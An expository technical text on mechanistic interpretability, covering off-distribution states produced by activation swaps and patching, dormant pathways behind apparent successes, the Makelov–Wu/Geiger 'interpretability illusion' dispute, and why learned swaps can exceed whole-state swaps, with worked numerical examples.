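A swap that sets the country of Paris to Japan and leaves its other attributes unchanged creates a state for a French-speaking city in Japan, at the latitude of Paris. The third premise of the argument from a swap to a concept requires the later layers to process this state through the mechanisms that run on ordinary inputs. They may not do so if the network never produces such a state on any input.

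The main study of this problem is *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* by Grant, Han and colleagues (2025). They call off-distribution states "divergent representations", show that common interventions produce them, and ask when these states undermine a conclusion.

### How a swap leaves the ordinary range

Suppose the states of one class, such as all states for "France", consist of two numbers and fill a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Copying the first number from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is √2 (about 1.41) from the centre, outside the disc. Both original states belong to the same class, so a swap can produce a state outside the class's region even when it isn't supposed to change the class.

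If the states are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9% of randomly chosen pairs give a state outside it, but Grant and colleagues prove that almost any shape has some pair that does. Swaps of individual numbers are certain to stay inside a set of states only if the set contains every combination of the values that its numbers take. The only convex sets that do are boxes with sides parallel to the axes. The same result applies to swaps along learned directions, because the values along perpendicular directions are another set of coordinates.

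### How far real interventions go

Grant and colleagues measured the divergence that three methods produce in Llama language models:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average states of two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces a state with its own reconstruction of it.
- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS) that also learns how many directions to swap.

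Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly how far the points in one cloud have to move, on average, to match another cloud. For all three methods, the altered states were further from ordinary states than a comparable set of ordinary states was. This happened even when accuracy on the task was high. They stress that divergence alone doesn't make a method's conclusions wrong.

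Some interventions work only when they change a network's internal states far more than the network does by itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models prompts with shuffled examples, such as "dog → gato", and added a function vector to restore the task. The vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the states for shuffled and correct prompts in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model. For comparison, they copied the final token's states from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The function vector produced 54% of the effect of this copying in Qwen and 82% in Llama. When shrunk to the length of the typical difference, it produced less than 2% in both.

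Swapping in the whole state from the correct prompt at the chosen layer alone also had almost no effect, so the function vector didn't work by recreating the model's ordinary state there. The model may still use that state, since the task may depend on states at several layers and positions. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

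### When divergence is harmless

Divergence can be harmless if the later layers ignore it. Suppose that the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and that a swap adds an unusual component v for which Wv = 0. Then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

so the next step gives the same result as without v. Grant and colleagues extend this idea from a matrix to all the remaining layers together. The behavioural null-space is the set of changes that leave the output the same for every state under consideration. A swap can flip the answer and still be harmless in this sense, provided that the part of the change that takes the state off-distribution lies in the null-space.

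For example, suppose the ordinary states include (1, 1) and (5, 5), the two numbers always rise together, and later layers use only the sign of the second number. Copying the second number from (1, 1) into (5, 5) gives (5, 1). No input produces this state, but the output stays the same because the second number is still positive.

Whether divergence is harmless also depends on the claim. If the output stays the same, divergence may be harmless to a claim about the remaining layers as a whole but still undermine a claim about one of them, because the unusual component could change what that layer computes before a later layer cancels the difference.

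### A decision that flips through a silent unit

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on ordinary inputs in the relevant context but affects the output after an intervention. Their example is a circuit with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units. ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

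- Unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- Unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- Unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The score is the sum of the three units, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two ordinary states, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for B. A mean-difference patch from B to A therefore adds (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
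|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 after the patch: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The patch changes both B states to class A, but for B1 the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive in all four ordinary states. The experiment therefore appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognises class A, even though the units that ordinarily do this contributed nothing to the change in B1.

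Patching B2 also produces a state that the network never reaches by itself, but the three units then take the values 0.25, 0 and 0, as they do for A1. Everything after these units therefore runs as it would on an ordinary input. So the same patch is pernicious for the other input but largely harmless for B2, at least for claims about the later layers.

As a check, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the line between the two ordinary A states. Unit 3 turns off and the score returns to zero, which they take to confirm that the flip depended on the divergence. That is right for B1, but projecting the patched B2 gives the same point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), so its flip disappears too, even though that flip went through an ordinary unit. The point lies midway between the two A states, but the network neither produces it nor classifies it as A.

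A subspace swap along the same direction would never activate unit 3. This unit depends only on the state's value along that direction and on h₃, which is always 1. The swap copies the value along that direction from an A state, for which unit 3 is inactive. It changes B2 to class A through units 1 and 2, while B1's score stays at zero. Mean-difference patching adds the same amount to every state, so it can overshoot where a swap would not.

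### Swapped values that are all ordinary

Copying values from a real run isn't always enough, as another example from Grant and colleagues shows. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

and the answer depends on the sign of y. On every ordinary input h₁ equals h₂, so they cancel, and the answer depends only on h₃ and h₄. The base state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and the source state (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ from the source produces (1, 3, 1, 1), for which y is also −1. The answer has flipped to the source's, and a researcher might conclude that h₂ carries the information behind it. Each number in the new state is within its ordinary range, but h₁ and h₂ never differ on an ordinary input. Grant and colleagues think that exact cancellation of this kind is unlikely in practical models.

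Unseen combinations can also make a swap fail when the network works perfectly on ordinary inputs. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a small network that answers whether two inputs are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

a = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

b = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and answers "true" if a + b is greater than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that a stands for the first input and b for the second. With (false, true) as the base and (true, false) as the source, copying a gives the state (0.45, 0.5). The hypothesis predicts "true", but the sum is 0.95, so the network answers "false".

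Across all pairs of inputs and both variables, six of the 32 swaps fail, for an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 81.25%. In all six, the swap creates a pair of values that no input produces. One small training step raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers on real inputs. The original 81.25% therefore partly measured how the network treats combinations that never arise on real inputs.

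### Effects that appear only in another context

An intervention can look harmless on the prompts a researcher tests and change the answer elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. They extend the ReLU circuit with a third class, C, and a number v that represents the context:

- Score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- Score for B = 0.25
- Score for C = unit 3 + v − 1

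The network gives the answer with the highest score, and A wins ties with B. After the patch to B1, unit 3 is 0.5 and the other units are zero. The scores are then 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and v − 0.5 for C, so the network answers A if v is below 0.75 and C if v is above it. In the four ordinary states, v must exceed a threshold of at least 1.25 for the network to answer C. In contexts where v is between 0.75 and 1.25, the patch therefore makes the network answer C, which neither class would ordinarily produce.

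A researcher who tested only contexts below 0.75 would see a clean change from B to A. Researchers cannot test every possible context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any divergence outside the null-space and repeating the intervention in a range of contexts.

### Training swaps to stay closer to ordinary states

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence with the counterfactual latent (CL) loss, an extra penalty for training a swap. If a swap should produce a state with country "France" and request "language", the researcher collects ordinary states that already have this combination and averages them. With h* for this average and ĥ for the swapped state, the penalty is

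½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

The penalty is lower when the swapped state is closer to the average in distance and direction. When Grant and colleagues added a small amount of this penalty to Boundless DAS on a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, divergence fell and IIA stayed about the same.

They also tested a version that applies the penalty only to the directions that carry the variables, and trains the swap on that penalty alone. They used a small network that sorts artificial states into ten classes. Two features determine the class, and 16 other numbers are noise. The table shows the results for classes that were held out when training the swap.

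| Training of the swap | Divergence | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the predicted output | 0.032 | 0.997 |
| CL loss only | 0.007 | 0.999 |

Divergence fell by more than three quarters while IIA barely changed, so a researcher looking only at IIA could not have known which swap stayed closer to the network's ordinary states.

The difference mattered more when Grant and colleagues learned directions on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing. The CL loss gave higher IIA on the new group. Across 30 training runs, IIA on the new group fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in divergence during training, and divergence accounted for 73% of the variance. These runs used different training losses, though, so the correlation doesn't show that divergence itself caused the poorer transfer.

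Grant and colleagues call the method a first step. It reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee that every hidden pathway stays inactive. They tested the modified version only in simple artificial settings, and they have no general way to tell which divergences are harmful to a given claim.

### What a distance flag can and cannot show

Later tools warn researchers about unusual states. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The library measures how far a patched state is from ordinary ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary states vary in each direction. If the distance is large, the library flags the state and labels the divergence "harmless" if the patch had a small effect or "pernicious" if it had a large one.

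The flag is a useful warning, but effect size is a poor way to sort the flagged states into pernicious and harmless. A swap that changes the concept exactly as intended should have a large effect, so it would count as pernicious if the state were unusual. A dormant change would count as harmless because it has little effect in the context tested. Nadaf describes the tool as a partial mitigation.

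Passing a distance check is also weak evidence that the network could reach a state by itself. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that states altered by steering, patching or noise had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and between 0.91 and 1.10 times their length, but most pairs of ordinary states were about as similar. The interventions shifted states by comparable amounts across positions but had an effect at only one, which is good evidence against general disruption. Distance measures can still miss a combination of features that never occurs in ordinary states.

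To see why, suppose the states in the earlier example, where c and r always agree, also include a third number that is always 50. The ordinary states (−1, −1, 50) and (1, 1, 50) have a cosine similarity of 0.998. If the first is the base, swapping in only c from the second gives (1, −1, 50), which has the same length as the base and a cosine similarity of 0.999 to it. By both measures, this impossible state is at least as close to the base as the second ordinary state is.

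Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance flags by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway was inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' ordinary answers didn't change, but an intervention could activate it. Liu and Chen then ran about 1.4 million interventions and switched the pathways off to see which successes depended on them, which told them which swaps had succeeded for the wrong reason.

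In one task, the models had to choose "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen compared successes that depended on a planted pathway with successes that didn't. A useful flag would usually rate the pathway-dependent successes as more unusual. Distance to the nearest ordinary state did so in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and pathway, which is below the 50% expected by chance. A measure based on the local shape of the ordinary states did equally badly. On a second task, about subject-verb agreement, neither measure exceeded 62%.

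Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the model's decision after a small, ordinary-looking change, while a genuine success often needs a larger change. The exact percentages depend on their mix of interventions, many of which they deliberately scaled up. When they included failed interventions, the same distances usually did better than chance. Distance can therefore help show that an intervention relies heavily on a hidden pathway, but it is a poor guide to which successes to trust.

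Their alternative test reruns the layers after the swap while keeping each MLP neuron within the range it has on ordinary inputs that lead to the same answer, and measures how much of the decision disappears. When individual neurons had left their ordinary ranges, the test ranked the wrong-mechanism success higher in 82% to 100% of comparisons. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, at 39% to 70% in the three larger models.

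On the unmodified models, the test flagged at most 0.8% of successful whole-state swaps, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS swaps as depending on neurons outside their usual range. The main exception was a form of DAS that Liu and Chen had barred from using the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on subject-verb agreement were flagged. The same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes that used the more visible planted pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations. The low figures for standard methods are therefore reassuring about single neurons but provide little evidence about combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at another position.

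### Doubling the Moon's distance

An impossible state may not be a problem for someone who accepts the interventionist theory of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* notes that humans cannot manipulate some causes, such as the Moon's gravity, which causes tides. Woodward's theory deals with these causes by allowing interventions that are only conceivable. In Dong's summary, Newtonian mechanics tells us how doubling the Moon's distance would affect the tides, even if no physically possible way of doubling it would be an ideal intervention.

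A neural network's weights determine an output for any set of activations, including sets the network never produces by itself. A researcher can create such a state with a swap and observe the result, so the swap is a legitimate test of whether changing those activations would change the output.

But a definite output isn't enough to support the claim about a concept. Newton's law applies the same formula at both distances, so we can attribute the weaker tide to the mechanism that produces today's tides. We have no comparable law for "country" that covers both the states a network reaches and those it doesn't. In the ReLU circuit, the weights fully determine what happens to the patched B1, but they do so through a previously inactive unit that determines the output.

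According to Dong, the special sciences rarely have rigorous laws, so researchers must rely on what they know about mechanisms. A network built only from ReLU units and sums offers a partial substitute for such laws. As long as the same units are active, it computes the same linear function, so it applies the same rule to an unseen state as to ordinary ones. Grant and colleagues therefore suggest checking the pattern of active units. Most language models also contain attention and other components that don't become linear when the active units are fixed, so the check would not establish that the same rule applies in those models.

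Even a constant rule isn't enough to show that the network uses a piece of information. The layer in which h₁ and h₂ cancel follows one linear formula for every state. On Woodward's theory, h₂ is a cause of y, because changing it while holding h₁ fixed changes y. The swap correctly detects this effect, but on ordinary inputs the network's answers never depend on the difference between h₁ and h₂.

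### Isolating a concept or staying on-distribution

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists two risks of activation patching: it may change correlated variables together, and it may create off-distribution states. If two concepts agree on every ordinary input, a researcher can't avoid both risks at once. Changing one concept alone creates a combination that no ordinary input produces, and staying among ordinary states means changing both concepts. This conflict comes from the inputs, so no choice of directions can remove it.

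Some steering methods try harder to stay on-distribution. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moves states along the curved surface that ordinary activations occupy, instead of in a straight line. When steering a model towards a target distribution, *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that straight-line steering tended to produce predictions that didn't fit the target, while steering along the surface kept them closer to it. Staying on the surface reduces the risk of a hidden pathway. But if the language always changes with the country along the surface, steering along it changes both, and its success can't show which one the model used.

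The best solution is to find ordinary inputs on which the two concepts differ. Suppose a researcher's prompts cover only cities in France, Germany and Japan, so each country has a different main language. Adding Vienna breaks this link, because Vienna is in a different country from Berlin but has the same main language. Swapping the whole state from a prompt about Vienna into one about Berlin changes the country but not the language, and the network produces the copied state by itself. The swap also carries over other differences between the cities, so the researcher would need more pairs to rule those out.

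The target of the CL loss is an average of ordinary states with the combination of values that the swap should create, so at least one input must produce that combination. In the Boundless DAS experiment, the original dataset contained few such inputs, and Grant and colleagues had to generate the rest.

Shih and colleagues used a similar approach to separate a stored value from the answer that usually follows it. They fine-tuned language models to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. Part of the state depended only on which moves had occurred, while one hidden bit also depended on their order. Two runs could therefore agree on the first part and differ in the hidden bit.

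The researchers took the replacement state from a real run with the opposite bit. They chose a source run whose next value differed from what the base run's next move should produce with the new bit. If the model used the bit, it should have applied the base run's next move to the new bit, whereas if the swap merely copied the source run's next answer, the model should have given that answer. In one version of the task, the model applied the base run's move to the new bit in 80% of cases and gave the source run's answer in 20%. In the other version, the gap was larger, at about 80 percentage points.

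This is much better evidence that the model uses the stored value than a swap in which the value and the next answer agree. But the researchers had trained these models to write the value down, so the result may not apply to concepts that a model learns without such training. The swap also left the network as a whole in an unusual state, because the visible text still showed the old bit while the internal state at that position carried the new one.

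Some pairs of concepts may have no inputs that separate them. Outside its overseas territories, every real French city is in Europe, and a made-up story about a French city in Asia would differ from ordinary prompts in many other ways. A researcher can still change one concept without the other, but has to check which parts of the network respond before attributing the result to the model's ordinary use of that concept.

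## The dispute over dormant pathways

A learned swap can succeed through a part of the network that contributes almost nothing to the task on ordinary inputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, called this an interpretability illusion. Several developers of distributed alignment search (DAS) replied within months that it was not an illusion. One of them, Atticus Geiger, co-authored both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The case is an example of the hidden pathways that Grant and colleagues describe, and is simple enough to work out by hand.

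### How two ineffective directions make an effective one

A swap along a direction can change the output only if the base and source inputs differ along it and the later layers respond to it. Makelov and colleagues noticed that these two properties can come from unrelated components of the direction. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the concept but has no effect on the output. The other is a dormant direction, which can affect the output but has about the same value on every ordinary input.

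Suppose a state consists of two numbers, the first disconnected and the second dormant. Going from base to source changes the state by (δ, 0). Along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71), the source lies 0.71δ from the base, so a swap adds

0.71δ × (0.71, 0.71) = (δ/2, δ/2)

The swap adds half of δ to the dormant number, which can now change the output. Swapping the first number alone adds (δ, 0), which has no effect on the output, and swapping the second alone adds nothing. If the direction makes an angle α with the first axis, the dormant number changes by δ cos α sin α. This change is largest at 45 degrees, so training that rewards a larger effect should favour a roughly equal mix of the two numbers.

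Makelov and colleagues built a small network in which such a swap looks like a complete success. The network turns an input x into the state (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Here the base input is 1 and the source input is 5.

| Swap | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ alone | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ alone | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ alone | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Diagonal of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

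The diagonal swap produces the source's output without changing h₃, the number that seems to carry x to the output.

### The position of a name

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in a language model, GPT-2 small. They used the task about Mary and John that MIB also includes, where the right answer is the name that appears only once ("Mary"). Wang and colleagues had already studied how the model does this task. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 output whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

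Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find two directions for the name's position, one in the residual stream after layer 8 and one in the 3,072 numbers inside that layer's MLP, both at the final token. They tested the directions on names, objects, places and a sentence template held out of training. The base and source differed only in the order of the first two names, so a successful swap should make the model answer "John".

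They also devised a test for the illusion. The 3,072 numbers inside an MLP affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that turns them into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the MLP's state must map to zero. These dimensions make up the matrix's null space, and a change within it can't affect the rest of the model. The directions perpendicular to the null space make up the row space. The researchers split each learned direction into its null-space and row-space parts and swapped along each part separately.

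The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the logit difference (the right name's logit minus the wrong name's). Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average. The share of swaps that flipped the answer is in brackets.

| Swap | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% (0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| Learned direction | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
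| Row-space part only | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| Null-space part only | 0% (0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

Copying the MLP's whole state slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, while swapping one direction within that state cut the preference almost in half. Removing the direction's null-space part eliminated most of this effect, even though that part has no effect on its own. This is because the null-space part supplied most of the difference between base and source, and the row-space part turned that difference into a change in the output. The two parts had similar lengths (0.65 and 0.75), as the 45-degree result predicts.

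In the residual stream, removing the null-space part made little difference. But this version of the test relies on the earlier analysis of the model. Every direction in the residual stream is read by at least one later component, so Makelov and colleagues used the directions that three of the name-copying heads do not read. As further evidence for the residual-stream direction, they found that it had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention between the two names, and that only the heads known to write the position wrote to it differently for the two name orders.

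Using more directions didn't remove the problem. Swapping 100 directions inside the MLP had an effect of 62%, which fell to 17% when the researchers split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts and swapped all 200. They also trained a swap inside an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real MLP's output. This had a larger effect than the swap inside the real MLP, so a direction of this kind doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned in training.

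### Changing a fact

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL, a larger model, and 40 pairs of facts covering eight relations. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction inside an MLP to replace one fact's answer with the other's, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Swaps along this direction very often succeeded, but swapping the whole MLP state or only the row-space part had almost no effect. The difference between the two subjects' states had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part and about 0.4 with the row-space part.

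This result also bears on methods such as ROME, which edits facts by adding a simple correction to the matrix that produces an MLP's output. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every swap along one direction inside an MLP, some correction of this kind changes the MLP's output at that token in the same way. Hase and colleagues had found that ROME can change a fact by editing layers that don't appear to store it, and a dormant pathway would explain how. Using such a pathway is acceptable in editing because the aim is to change the model, but a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact.

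Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any MLP between a component that writes information and one that reads it. The MLP's output matrix can write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads. Information in the residual stream also tends to survive inside the MLP, where much of it can fall in the output matrix's null space. They tested only two tasks, though, so their claim that the problem is common rested largely on this argument.

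### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accept that these swaps exist but reject the word "illusion". A network's inputs make its state vary along certain directions, and nothing prevents some of that variation from lying in the null space of the next matrix. A faithful representation spread over many numbers will therefore usually have a null-space part. In their view, a well-supported example would be "latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion", and interpretability methods should find it.

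Their main example is the small network above. The direction of h₃, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the right one, has a row-space part of (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along this part changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. On this calculation, the right direction loses 80% of its effect and fails the test.

The calculation is wrong because a subspace swap requires a direction of length one, and this part has length 0.45. Rescaled, it becomes (0, 0.89, 0.45), and the swap gives 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss completely, although Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The example does expose another weakness in the test. The network has a single output, so its row space contains a single direction, and the supposedly illusory diagonal has the same rescaled row-space part as h₃. Both pass, so the test can't tell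 them apart. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the row space has 768 dimensions.

Their general point about null spaces is right, but the test is whether the effect remains when the null-space part of the direction is removed, as it did in the residual stream. A direction can pass even if part of it lies in the null space.

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the MLP experiment found anything worth explaining. The swap flipped the answer only 4.2% of the time, in a model that gets about 91.6% of these sentences right, and they regard this as a failure to find relevant structure. They add that a percentage change in the logit difference can mislead. If the probability of the right name fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference would fall by about 50%, though the model's behaviour would hardly have changed.

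The logit difference averages about 3.3, so a reduction of 46.7% takes typical odds from about 27 to 1 in favour of the right name to about 6 to 1, which still favours the right name. Makelov and colleagues note that several heads write the position, so one component can matter even if changing it alone doesn't flip the answer. But Wu and colleagues are right that a researcher who required a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would never have claimed that this MLP controls the name's position. Someone who ranks components by their effect on the logits is more likely to make that claim.

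Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return one particular answer. It might not work for any other pair, so its success would be poor evidence for a variable such as "city". The conference version of the original paper also says that the illusion appears strongest when a method overfits a small dataset. The objection doesn't apply to the experiment on names, which used new names and a new template for testing.

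Wu and colleagues then ran their own experiments on GPT-2 small, training DAS on 200 pairs of sentences and testing it on an unseen template. IIA for the name's position was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% inside the MLP, close to the original results. They also tracked the position through the layer and found that IIA was about 11% in the state entering layer 8, 48% in the output of its attention component and 69% in the state leaving the layer. No single attention head was enough, so the heads seem to carry the position jointly.

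Both groups therefore agree that attention writes the position and that this MLP contributes little or nothing. They disagree about how to describe a direction inside the MLP that still affects the answer. Wu and colleagues also report a learned swap for the identity of the right name. It succeeded 13% of the time in the outputs of the attention heads, where copying the whole state never succeeded. They count this as a new alignment, but Makelov and colleagues would check the same pattern for a dormant pathway.

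### The same network in other coordinates

Wu and colleagues argue that the small network has more than one correct description. It computes x, but we can also write this as x − x + x, with the diagonal carrying one copy of x and another direction cancelling it. Makelov and colleagues concede a similar point in an appendix. They describe the state by three new directions, all of length one and perpendicular to one another:

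| Direction | Value on input x | Weight in the output | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.71, 0.71, 0), the diagonal | 0.71x | 1.41 | Carries x |
| (−0.41, 0.41, −0.82) | −1.22x | 0 | Disconnected |
| (−0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0 | 1.73 | Dormant |

Now the diagonal carries x to the output, and h₃ is a mixture of the disconnected direction and the dormant one. The "right" and "illusory" directions have exchanged roles. Both descriptions give the same output for every state, so no experiment on this network could favour one over the other.

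Makelov and colleagues think real models are different. They say that making the MLP direction look meaningful in the same way would require mixing activations inside the MLP with activations from other components. Attention heads and MLPs seem to do different things, so mixing them would probably give a worse explanation. The researchers accept that calling the direction illusory becomes "much more tenuous" if we can freely redraw the boundaries between components.

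We can also describe the earlier two-number state, still within the MLP, by the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both vary with the concept and affect the output, but their effects cancel on ordinary inputs. A swap along one diagonal changes only one of these effects, so they no longer cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this description unlikely, partly because strong features that almost exactly cancel should be rare. That would be a good argument if the model had learned the two features separately, but here the cancellation follows from how we chose the diagonals, so it needs no coincidence. Their result with random weights is better evidence, because no training had shaped that MLP to represent anything.

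### Which questions an experiment can answer

Experiments can show whether a swap works on new examples, whether its effect survives without the null-space part, and whether the MLP's output normally changes much with the concept. For the name's position, the results support Makelov and colleagues' account of how the swap worked. But whether the MLP does nothing or contains two effects that cancel depends on whether we explain the model in terms of whole components or directions within them.

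A researcher who wants to know whether a model uses a concept may not have to choose between the two descriptions. Under both, the change in the MLP's whole state on ordinary inputs doesn't push the answer towards the other name. So the swap shows that someone could influence the answer by changing the MLP's state, but not that the MLP carries the name's position to the answer.

Later work suggests that the problem isn't limited to the inside of an MLP. Makelov and colleagues recommend learning swaps in the residual stream, which they regard as a bottleneck. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested learned directions in the residual streams of six small models, at 18,221 combinations of layer and part of a sentence. At 4,300 of them, a DAS direction changed the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of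 replacing the entire input and nine in ten below 43%.

When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later layers' attention patterns at their base-run values, 75% of the total effect at these places disappeared. The learned swaps had therefore worked largely by changing which positions later attention heads attended to. The residual stream at the final position is a bottleneck for what the model does there, but the residual stream at a single earlier word is not a bottleneck for the whole model, because later layers can also use information from other positions.

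Tanyel and Ayvaz also consider whether a second feature in the same state could have hidden the concept's effect by cancelling it. They answer that the rest of the network receives only the net effect, which was close to zero. That near-zero effect shows that the state passes on almost nothing about the concept, but two cancelling features would give the same result. They accept that copying the whole state can't settle whether to call such an effect an illusion. The size of an effect doesn't identify a dormant pathway either. In the small network, the diagonal swap has exactly the same effect as copying the whole state, and in GPT-2 the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust has a larger one.

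*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries to avoid the problem by choosing directions without using the output. The method divides a state into parts that carry as little information about one another as possible, so that a part from one run is more likely to fit with the rest of the state from another. In the small network, this criterion would rule out both the diagonal and h₃, since each shares x with the rest of the state. The only direction that varies and shares nothing with the rest is (0.71, 0, 0.71). Swapping along it gives (5, 0, 5), a state the network produces by itself. A drawback is that concepts that nearly always vary together, such as a city's country and continent, would probably end up in the same part.

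## Learned swaps that do more than copying the whole state

In published experiments, a learned swap often changes the output more than copying the whole state does, even though it copies only part of that state. On the CausalGym benchmark, distributed alignment search (DAS) typically scores two to three times as high as the whole-state swap. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) report in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* that swapping a single learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8% in Pythia-1.4b, on a scale where copying the whole state at the same place scores 100%.

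Swapping part of a state with a learned swap sometimes has a larger effect than copying the whole state. The size of an effect therefore doesn't measure how much of a concept a state carries, because part of a state can't carry more of the concept than the whole. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz call the difference between the two effects the excess, and conclude that it comes largely from the way researchers train the swap rather than from the network.

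### The whole-state swap as a reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz measure effects by the change in the logit of the source's answer minus the logit of the base's answer. Suppose this difference is −4 on the base prompt, about Germany, and 4 on the source prompt, about France. Replacing the entire input then changes the difference by 8, which is the total effect. A swap with three times the total effect would raise the difference to 20, so the model would favor "Paris" by a margin five times as large as on the prompt about France.

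Every learned swap is compared with the whole-state swap at the same place. The whole-state swap copies everything the network computed there and isn't trained, so training can't have enlarged its effect.

Copying the whole state has exactly the total effect in two cases: when the swap covers all positions in a layer and the prompts have the same length, and when the swap is at the readout, the state at the final position after the last layer. Only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits come after the readout, and they use no other state, so copying the readout reproduces the source's output.

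When a swap changes only one position in an earlier layer, the model can still use information from other positions, so the researcher has to measure the effect of swapping the whole state there. That effect can exceed the total effect. In Pythia-410m, copying the states at the two words that express the sentiment of a film review produced up to 121.7% of the total effect. The researcher should therefore compare a learned swap inside the network with the whole-state swap at the same place, not with the total effect.

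### Why a part can exceed the whole

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Let w be the gradient, which lists how much the logit difference rises per unit increase in each number of the state. Adding a small change v to the state then has an effect of about

w · v

This is a first-order approximation, which treats the rest of the network as linear. The whole-state swap adds Δ, so its effect is w · Δ. Now take a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length one. Swapping along d₁ adds only the part of Δ that lies along it, which is (d₁ · Δ) d₁. All these parts add up to Δ, so their effects add up to the effect of the whole:

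w · Δ = (w · d₁)(d₁ · Δ) + (w · d₂)(d₂ · Δ) + …

A part exceeds the whole exactly when the remaining parts have a negative effect between them.

For example, take a state of two numbers with w = (3, −1) and Δ = (2, 2).

| Swap | Change to the state | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (2, 2) | 4 |
| First number | (2, 0) | 6 |
| Second number | (0, 2) | −2 |
| Best single direction, (0.97, 0.23) | (2.34, 0.55) | 6.47 |
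| The direction perpendicular to it, (−0.23, 0.97) | (−0.34, 1.45) | −2.47 |

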